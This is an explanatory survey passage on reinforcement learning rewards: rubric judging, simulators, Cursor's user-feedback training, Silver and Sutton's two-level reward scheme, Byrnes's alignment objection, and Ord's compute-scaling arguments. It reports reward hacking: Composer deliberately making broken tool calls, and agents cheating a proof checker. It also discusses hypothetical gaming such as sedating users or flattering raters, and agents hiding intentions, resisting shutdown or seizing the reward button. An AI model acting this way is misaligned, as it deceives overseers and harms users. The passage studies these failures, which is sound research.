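For work that no program can check, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which introduced one form of the method, points out that a checkable answer is a rubric with a single criterion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports that the method raised scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, by up to 31% compared with training on a judge's overall rating.

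Because the rubric's points are added together, an answer that omits the most important item can outscore one that includes it. Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to get urgent help and 2 points for each of five easier items, such as fluids and clothing. An answer with the urgent advice and one easy item earns 7 of 15 points, while an answer with all five easy items but no urgent advice earns 10.

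*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents this problem in Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Rubric training raised the smaller model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, its answers were four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

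Shortening the answers by 42% didn't change the physicians' score, so length alone didn't explain the decline. Changing how the criteria add up helped more. The study's method, ProRubric, puts related criteria into groups, and a group earns points only if the answer meets all of them. In the fever example, grouping the urgent advice with three of the easy items would reduce the bad answer's reward from 10 points to 4. Each group also lists a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. ProRubric raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

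Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat the same problem as one of recall and precision. An ordinary rubric measures recall, the share of the desired content that the answer contains. They add precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, and combine the two as

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $\beta$ sets how much recall counts. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.2 scores only 0.33, while one with 0.7 for both scores 0.7. Padding no longer pays. A model trained on the ordinary rubric beat its own untrained version in only 10.6% of comparisons on medical questions. With the new reward, it won 68.0%.

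Judges have other weaknesses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content. *ImpossibleRubrics* shows that when the evidence provided doesn't answer a question, rubrics written by AI can give more points to an unsupported guess than to an honest admission that the answer isn't there. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how such hacks develop by deliberately biasing judges and observing what models learn from them.

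### Results on tasks that are hard to check

Rubric training does improve some kinds of open-ended work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares it with imitation, in which the same model with 4 billion parameters trained on sample answers instead:

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary rubrics | ProRubric | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench (writing) | 49.2 | 64.6 | 67.1 | 63.9 |
| Creative-v3 (creative writing) | 27.9 | 35.0 | 37.7 | 35.5 |
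| Arena-Hard (dialogue) | 12.9 | 17.3 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 26.1 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 35.1 |
| ResearchQA (science questions) | 51.8 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 63.2 |

The gains in writing are large, but imitation achieves most of them and beats ordinary rubric training on four of these five tests. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, where it raised the score by 3.6 points and imitation lowered it by 5.1. So far, these results are weak evidence that RL can improve open-ended work beyond the examples people already have.

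It is also hard to know how much better the answers are. Two AI judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. In writing, both preferred the trained model almost every time, and in medicine both preferred the untrained one. In science, one judge chose the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. If strong judges disagree that much, a reward based on either one is not very trustworthy. Even the physicians' criteria were applied by an AI judge, so these studies don't show what doctors or readers would think.

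Partial checks can help. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's attempts by correctness first and uses a learned judge only to order attempts that are equally correct. If three of six attempts are correct, the wrong attempt that the judge rates highest comes fourth and receives an advantage of −0.4. If the judge rated it highest of all six, ranking by the judge alone would give it the maximum, +2. On four sets of medical questions, this method averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for training on correctness alone and 60.0% before training. The benefit carried over to open-ended medical questions graded with a rubric. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites similar work in which combining checkable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

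### Simulators

A simulator can score actions that would be slow or dangerous to try. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent looking for stronger materials could take its reward from a simulator's measurements of properties such as tensile strength.

A strong optimiser will also find the simulator's mistakes. If a million candidate materials all have a true strength of 100, and the simulator's typical error is 10, the best-looking candidate will score about 149, entirely because of error. Searching more candidates makes this worse because the largest error grows. Engineers can test the top candidate in a laboratory and correct the simulator, but then the speed of laboratory testing limits progress. Genewein and colleagues add that new organisms and complex weather are impossible to simulate precisely enough over long periods.

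### Measurements from the world, and a case of reward hacking

Cursor has a grounded reward for Tab, its model that suggests code edits, because it can see whether programmers accept each suggestion. After training on this signal, Cursor reported that Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but different from learning to write better code.

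Cursor also trains its agent Composer on how real users respond to it, and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. The gains are modest. daily.dev reports that users doing their own work kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

This training also led to reward hacking. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and reports that Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose. For example, if success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0, a real attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call is then the better choice. Counting broken calls as failures removes this loophole. Composer also learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized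 for a bad edit before it had edited anything.

Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real, because they complain, which turns every attempted hack into a kind of bug report. This is true of a coding assistant that stops doing its job, but a user who asks for investment advice may take ten years to discover that it was bad, and may never learn whether the advice or the market was responsible. Silver and Sutton's example of an agent rewarded for lowering carbon dioxide has a similar problem, since billions of people also affect carbon dioxide levels.

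### The two-level scheme

No single measurement captures what a person wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward that a neural network calculates from many signals, depending on the user's goal. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise this reward. At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. One way to write the scheme is

$$\max_{w}\ F(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_w \mid \pi\right]$$

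where $w$ stands for the network's weights, $R_w$ for the reward it calculates, $\pi_w$ for the policy that earns the most of it and $F$ for the user's satisfaction with that policy. The attraction is that a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning. A user who gives one rating a week provides 52 numbers a year, while a watch that records heart rate every minute provides more than 500,000.

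In their fitness example, a user asks the agent to improve their fitness, and the network bases the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that each signal runs from 0 to 1 and the reward is their weighted sum. At first steps have a weight of 0.6, and sleep and heart rate 0.2 each. The agent recommends long daily runs, and the user reports being exhausted. The network then lowers the weight on steps to 0.2 and raises the other two to 0.4 each, so a moderate programme earns a higher reward than the long runs.

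| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long daily runs | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Moderate programme | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Sedating the user | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The last two plans game the reward in ways that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has pointed out. An agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user so that they sleep more. With the first set of weights, the paint shaker earns more reward than any honest plan. The feedback happens to fix that, but sedating the user then earns the most.

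The real proposal is more flexible than a weighted sum. Its network also takes in the agent's conversations with the user, so it could learn to penalise sedation in particular. But it would learn this from the user's feedback, which might come only after the agent had tried the plan. If satisfaction is what ultimately counts, the agent can also game the upper level by flattering the user or pressuring them to give good ratings. The scheme would probably work for an ordinary fitness app, whose agent can only make suggestions, but it gets riskier as the agent becomes able to do more.

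### The evaluation problem

People can correct a bad reward as long as they can recognise bad work. What Genewein and colleagues call the "Evaluation Problem" arises when systems become better than their judges. Training needs feedback that is frequent enough to learn from, covers general intelligence and stays reliable for work that no person could have done. Nobody knows how to provide this. Without it, progress could stall, or systems could get better at exploiting the evaluation instead.

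Automated evaluations are built for behaviour that their designers expect. When agents can't reach a goal in the usual way, they try unusual ones, some of which the evaluator can hardly assess. At a simulated mathematics conference, for example, agents cheated by exploiting a bug in the proof checker. People can't take over the judging because they are too slow and may not understand the work, as with AlphaGo's Move 37.

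Genewein and colleagues consider two approaches. Developers could automate the writing of tests, for instance by having one system set problems for another or by making systems compete, though it is unclear how a manageable number of such tests could measure general intelligence. Developers could also reward progress on an open-ended goal, such as advancing science, which a system can't achieve without broad ability, but the feedback would be rare and noisy. AI could also help watch for cheating, as some agents at the conference did, though these monitors would have to resist persuasion and collusion.

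### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents, which he expects to resemble MuZero more than today's language models. He objects to their confidence that such agents will do what people want. He argues that nobody has yet found a reward that would make such an agent care about people, and that every version of the two-level scheme would produce an agent that doesn't care about them.

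Byrnes starts from the difference between knowing and wanting. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but that gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already want some. Similarly, an agent can learn exactly what hurts people without caring whether they get hurt. Most people do care, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives, part of the brain's own reward function. Nobody knows how that part works, so nobody can copy it into a machine.

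Language models are a partial exception, because pretraining makes them imitate people directly. A model that has learned to write like a considerate person will tend to act like one. An agent that learns everything from rewards doesn't start with that tendency, so it will cooperate only as long as cooperating increases its reward.

Byrnes expects developers to overlook the problem because their usual way of fixing agents works so well at first. When an agent misbehaves, as one did in the boat-racing game Coast Runners by going round in circles to collect points, programmers switch it off, change the reward and try again. But an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off as an obstacle, and may hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. Even a good reward might not be enough, because such agents choose plans with a learned value function, which can differ from the reward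 in situations they have never met. People similarly avoid an addictive drug because they foresee that they would enjoy it too much.

### The replies

Silver's first reply, from a podcast that Byrnes quotes, relies on human feedback. The classic worry is that a machine told to make paperclips would cover the world with them. Silver says that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change its reward long before that happened, though he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes responds that the agent could also reduce signs of distress by controlling the people who show them. Composer's broken tool calls are a harmless version of this, since the agent avoided bad feedback without doing better work. Silver's reply is convincing only if people can complain in time and the agent can't interfere with their complaints.

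His second reply, which he gave to WIRED, is that researchers can first observe in simulation how agents treat others. This would be better than finding out in the real world, and it could expose an agent that is openly callous. But researchers would still need a reward that fixes the problem. If they kept changing the reward until the agent behaved well, they would be using the method that Byrnes expects to fail once agents can hide their intentions.

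Observation also works only if the agent behaves the same way when it thinks the situation is real. Cassano's experience at Cursor suggests that language models can sometimes tell the difference. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them. Silver's agents might be less likely to recognise a test, since they would never have read about AI tests. But they would have practised only in the simulation, so their good behaviour might depend on features that the real world lacks.

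Ravi Mhatre, one of Silver's investors, told WIRED that the approach may make AI easier to align because it depends less on human behaviour. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks imitating people is the main reason language models seem kind. Mhatre has a point, since people's writing contains plenty of cruelty and deceit, but leaving that writing out doesn't give an AI better values.

Sutton asked in a talk why people already fear AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that Sutton himself reasons about future agents' algorithms to predict what they will be able to do, and that the same kind of reasoning applies to what they will want.

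A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable agents. AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose rewards it couldn't hack. An agent that learns to write papers that merely look good will never become a great scientist, so reward hacking would limit an AI's abilities as well as make it dangerous. Byrnes replied that people can often judge a result without understanding how it came about, as anyone can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry. A developer could press a reward button only after the agent had actually earned a billion dollars. This would produce a capable agent, but it would work only until the agent could seize the button.

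The evidence since then is mixed. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings with flawed instructions or scoring and found that all of them exploited the flaws, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. Byrnes was therefore too optimistic in expecting companies to fix this kind of cheating very soon without new ideas. Models still became much more capable, which counts against the idea that reward hacking has to be solved first. But the most impressive progress was in mathematics, where a reliable checker exists, so the commenter could still be right about open-ended work.

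Byrnes's objection applies most directly to Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to use no human data. It applies less to language models with some reinforcement learning added, because he thinks their behaviour still comes mostly from human text. But he expects them to become more callous and deceptive as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of their training. He thinks a suitable reward probably exists, and he is trying to find one by studying how the human brain produces compassion.

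## How much computing reinforcement learning needs

A reward that nobody can cheat is still of little use if learning from it takes too much computing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in 2025 that language models learn so little from each attempt that companies would soon be unable to afford much more reinforcement learning. He also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but data from 2026 cast doubt on that assumption.

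### One bit per attempt

Pretraining corrects a model at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give a reward only at the end of a long chain of thought. Ord quantifies this difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford. He measures information in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question with even odds.

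Language models choose among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so a model that knows nothing learns about 16 bits from seeing the next one. A model that knows how common each token is learns about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when it can also use the preceding text, it learns about 3. Ord checks the last figure against GPT-4. By his estimate, its weights can store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits and it trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

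A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If an agent writes a million tokens before it succeeds or fails, it gets three million times less per token than in pretraining.

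Most attempts provide less than one bit. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, but 0.47 when it is 0.1 and only 0.08 when it is 0.01 or 0.99. Very high reliability is therefore expensive to train, because a model that already succeeds 99% of the time learns almost nothing from a typical attempt.

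Ord warns against reading too much into these ratios. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and developers can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. Also, much of what pretraining teaches is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training, so the rewards for correct answers carried at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining had supplied about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. Yet the rewards helped make the model's AIME accuracy five times as high. A little information evidently has a large effect when it only has to bring out skills that the model mostly has. Ord's argument is more worrying for skills that a model would have to learn from rewards alone.

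### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

The second argument in Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of using more computing on a reasoning model. A company can train it longer with RL, or let it reason longer about each question. OpenAI's announcement of o1 had a chart for each, both covering a 100-fold increase in computing. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

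On a logarithmic scale, RL's line is about half as steep, so it needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. If 100-fold more reasoning takes a model from 20% to 80%, RL needs a 10,000-fold increase. Ord looked for the same pattern in other published charts:

| Chart | What Ord reads from it |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME | 100 times more reasoning raises accuracy from about 20% to 80% |
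| OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles | Longer reasoning helps about as much as on AIME |
| o1 and o3 during RL training | 10,000 times more RL raises AIME accuracy from about 26% to 88% |
| o1 compared with o3 | o3 had about 10 times more RL and needs a third of the tokens for the same score |
| o3 compared with GPT-5 on programming and science tests | GPT-5 needs a third of the tokens for the same score |
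| Computing used for xAI's Grok models | RL used about as much computing as pretraining for Grok 4 |

The figure of 10,000 is approximate. A rise from 33% to 66% for a 100-fold increase implies a roughly 4,300-fold increase for the full 60 points, and the o3 training chart gives about 7,400-fold. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence, because Ord infers that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3 on the grounds that this would fit the pattern. All the direct evidence on RL comes from one company, and most of it from one mathematics contest.

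Companies kept increasing RL despite the poor returns because they had started with so little of it. If RL begins at 1% of the computing used for pretraining, the first tenfold increases are almost free:

| RL, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

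Ord estimates that each of these tenfold increases in RL helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Suppose a company spends as much on running its model as it spent on pretraining it, and call that amount one unit. Tripling the tokens would cost two more units, while raising RL from 0.1 to 1 unit would cost only 0.9, so more RL is the better choice. The next increase, from 1 to 10 units, would cost 9, which is cheaper than tripling the tokens only if the company spends more than 4.5 units on running the model. A very popular model could justify that increase, but the one after it would be cheaper only if running the model cost more than 45 units.

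In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase in RL computing. In the November version, he allowed for one or two.

### Trading training against search

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord draws on Andy Jones's 2021 work with AlphaZero. Jones trained agents on board games of different sizes. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), an agent's Elo rating rose predictably with the computing used for training, and this relationship changed predictably with the size of the game. A less trained agent could also compensate by searching more during play. Ord estimates that 1,000 times more search has roughly the same effect as 100 times more training, and notes that Villalobos and Atkinson reached a similar estimate in 2023.

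Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as the one before. By Jones's estimate of the trade-off between pretraining and longer reasoning, computing for reasoning would have to increase 1,000-fold to produce the same improvement. Computing for RL would have to increase by the square of that, a million-fold. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, Ord calculates that this would mean replacing every chip with five data centres as large as the original and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

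One step in these estimates is weak. More reinforcement learning helped Jones's agents more than the same increase in search, but in OpenAI's charts it helped less, so the low return can't be a property of RL in general. A likely reason for the difference is that AlphaZero's search gives it a training target for every move, as well as the result of each game. Language models would need something similar to get the same benefit, and DeepSeek's attempt to build it for them failed.

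### The reply from Epoch AI

The research institute Epoch AI accepts much of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that longer reasoning often seems more efficient than more RL for tasks that a model can already solve by reasoning longer. But it points out that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of reasoning.

Epoch AI doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts whose original axes had no numbers, although he also used a later version of the o1 chart that gives the relative scale. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the cost, and the methods have probably improved since. In one academic comparison, a newer method's scores rose more than twice as steeply as those of DeepSeek's GRPO. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold,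 the same as for longer reasoning. However, the experiments in that comparison used far less computing than o1 or o3.

The other part of the reply is that the same performance is getting cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

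Genewein and colleagues cite similar estimates, one as high as 13-fold a year, though part of the fall comes from price competition. Epoch AI adds that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones look better on benchmarks than in practice, so the true trend may be slower. Falling prices are a good reason to doubt that only rich customers will ever be able to afford long reasoning. They answer Ord's main point less well, because a fall in the price of existing abilities is little guide to what the next one will cost.

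### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how performance will grow with computing. Developers have long used such laws to plan pretraining, and researchers are now looking for them in RL. The largest public study is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues' *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 similar problems held back from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

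$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the share of attempts that are correct after training with an amount of computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the share would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that achieves half the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is.

For their best method, ScaleRL, the ceiling was 0.61. Suppose the model starts at 0.21, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,000 GPU-hours. After 8,000 GPU-hours, $C_{\text{mid}}/C$ is 0.25, so the model has achieved 1/1.25, or 80%, of the possible gain of 0.40. Its score is 0.21 + 0.32 = 0.53. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours adds 0.12 to the score. Going from 8,000 to 32,000 adds less than 0.06, and going from 32,000 to 128,000 adds less than 0.02.

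Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results when they continued the run to 100,000. Some choices raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but the order of the training problems mostly affected how quickly the model improved. A method that did better early on could have a lower ceiling and end up worse, so researchers who rely on a short test can choose the wrong method.

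The 61% ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so it does not rule out further gains from RL. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and developers can also move on to new problems, as AlphaGo Zero did whenever its opponent improved. A single curve does not show whether RL on language models can keep renewing its problems in this way.

It is also hard to predict when performance will level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted two formulas to their runs with Qwen3-14B, the S-curve and a straight line in which every doubling of computing adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly up to step 200. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The forecasts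 were reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for programming and planning. Ord's slopes have the same limitation. He acknowledges that a stretch that looks straight may be the middle of an S-curve.

### A game in which the smaller model won

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether scaling laws also hold for agents that learn games from scratch. They used Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a game of fighting and exploration. Both generate new levels, so an agent can't memorise them. Average score was a poor basis for prediction because it can jump when the agent learns a new skill. The researchers therefore had agents play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings from the wins. For Craftax, they found

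$$\text{Elo} = 223.86\,\log_{10} C - 1987$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Ten times more computing adds about 224 points, enough to beat the less trained agent on about 78% of levels. At $10^{18}$ operations the formula gives about 2,043 points, and the best agents reached 2,088. At $10^{19}$ it gives about 2,267, and the agent reached 2,186. It still scored 54.0% in Craftax, compared with 20.6% for the best published result before it, but it played 135 billion frames to the earlier agent's 4 billion.

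One finding contradicted the usual rule that larger models do better as computing increases. In Craftax, the larger of two models was ahead with $10^{14}$ operations, the smaller was ahead with three times as many, and the larger led again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because of how the agent leaves the first level. The way to the next level is already open there but hard to reach, while on every other level the agent has to defeat eight enemies to open it. The agent therefore first learns to fight, and later learns to skip the fighting and head for the dungeon. In their view, replacing one skill with another didn't require a bigger network, and the smaller one could play more games with the same computing.

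The researchers conclude that a single law may not hold for every environment. This is a problem for any forecast that extends a curve from mathematics to RL in general. It is probably a bigger problem for agents that learn in large simulated worlds, where they would acquire and drop many skills, than for a language model practising one kind of task.

### Had pretraining stalled?

Ord's outlook was bleak partly because he thought RL had to make up for the shortcomings of pretraining. GPT-4.5 had used about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and OpenAI soon retired it. Many people blamed this on the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of good human-written text. Genewein and colleagues think RL might get developers past it fairly smoothly.

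In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its base models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence produced by training models to predict text. His measure, log-perplexity, is the average log loss per token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A token that the model gave a 40% probability has a loss of 0.92.

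That is close to GPT-4's average of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 had averaged about 0.99, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and just under one at the new.

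Ord was therefore largely right about the period he was describing. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the stall was temporary. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate of improvement that followed may not last.

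The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text from its own code, and after GPT-4 it changed the way its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the score. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. A falling loss also doesn't show that the supply of human text is unlimited, because better algorithms, more computing or artificial data could have lowered the loss.

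The faster fall has not produced an equally sharp bend in broader measures of ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long series of tokens, which a test of predicting one token at a time would not measure.

### What reinforcement learning contributed meanwhile

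If OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced from 2023 to late 2025, something else improved its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, so models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from RL.

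In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those whose base models predict text equally well, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. That includes longer reasoning and other kinds of post-training as well as RL. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

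The timing of recent progress points to the same conclusion. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic in late 2025. He suggests that each company sped up once, when it adopted RL on a large scale. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computing per answer all arrived within a few months, so the timing can't show which of them caused the speedup. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and so differs from the tasks in most recent RL training.

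Pretraining and RL also help each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and that this relationship became more consistent with more RL. A better base model succeeds more often at hard problems, so more of its attempts carry useful information. Ord's slopes, which describe RL on the base models of 2024 and 2025, may be too pessimistic for the stronger models that followed.

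### The share of computing that goes to RL

Companies publish few figures on how they divide their computing. The clearest is from Khatri and colleagues, who put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL) at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing used for its pretraining. They also report that the computing used for RL increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In July 2025, xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed RL using about as much computing as pretraining. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* guessed that the same might be nearly true of GPT-5. Genewein and colleagues report that post-training as a whole has begun to use more computing than pretraining, so RL's share has probably risen since.

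Most of the increases in RL that add little to total training compute are therefore over. The commenter expected RL to catch up with pretraining only once, and expected the gain to move progress forward by less than a year. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies a company's total training compute by 5.5, and the one after that multiplies it by another nine. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the first of these increases would take about 15 months.

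At that pace, a million-fold increase in computing would take ten years. Ord thinks an increase of that size would match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It would take six years if better algorithms helped RL as much as they have helped AI in general, because effective computing would then grow tenfold a year. But the six-year estimate also assumes that spending on hardware keeps growing 2.5-fold every year, which adds up to a more than 240-fold increase.

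## Does skill learned in one domain carry over to others?

Reinforcement learning costs a company much less if skill carries over between fields. If training on mathematics also makes a model better at legal work, the company can spend its computing on problems that a program can check. Otherwise, someone has to build separate practice tasks and rewards for law, medicine and accounting.

### General algorithms and general agents

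AlphaZero's algorithm was general enough that engineers could apply it to chess, shogi and Go with hardly any changes. But each game needed its own network, so practice at chess contributed nothing to shogi.

A general agent is a single trained system that can do many kinds of task, including some it never practised. Transfer occurs when practice at one task improves performance at another. A general algorithm without transfer could still produce superhuman systems in many fields, but only one field at a time, and only where someone could supply a simulator and a score.

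DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) was an attempt to produce a general agent through reinforcement learning alone. It trained on a vast number of automatically generated tasks in a simulated 3D world, where hidden rules determined what happened when objects touched. An automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. DeepMind then tested the agent on held-out tasks, giving it several tries at each. Its weights stayed fixed during these tests, but it had a memory and used its early tries to work out the rules. It adapted about as quickly as human players. The held-out tasks had new rules but came from the same simulated world, so the result is evidence of transfer within one kind of environment but little evidence of transfer beyond it.

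SIMA 2, which DeepMind presented in November 2025, is built on the language model Gemini. It plays commercial 3D video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind held out entire games from its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 completed considerably more tasks in both than the first SIMA, although it still struggled with long tasks and could keep only a short stretch of play in memory. ASKA is the cleaner test of transfer, since Gemini's training data presumably included a great deal about Minecraft.

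### What training on mathematics does to other skills

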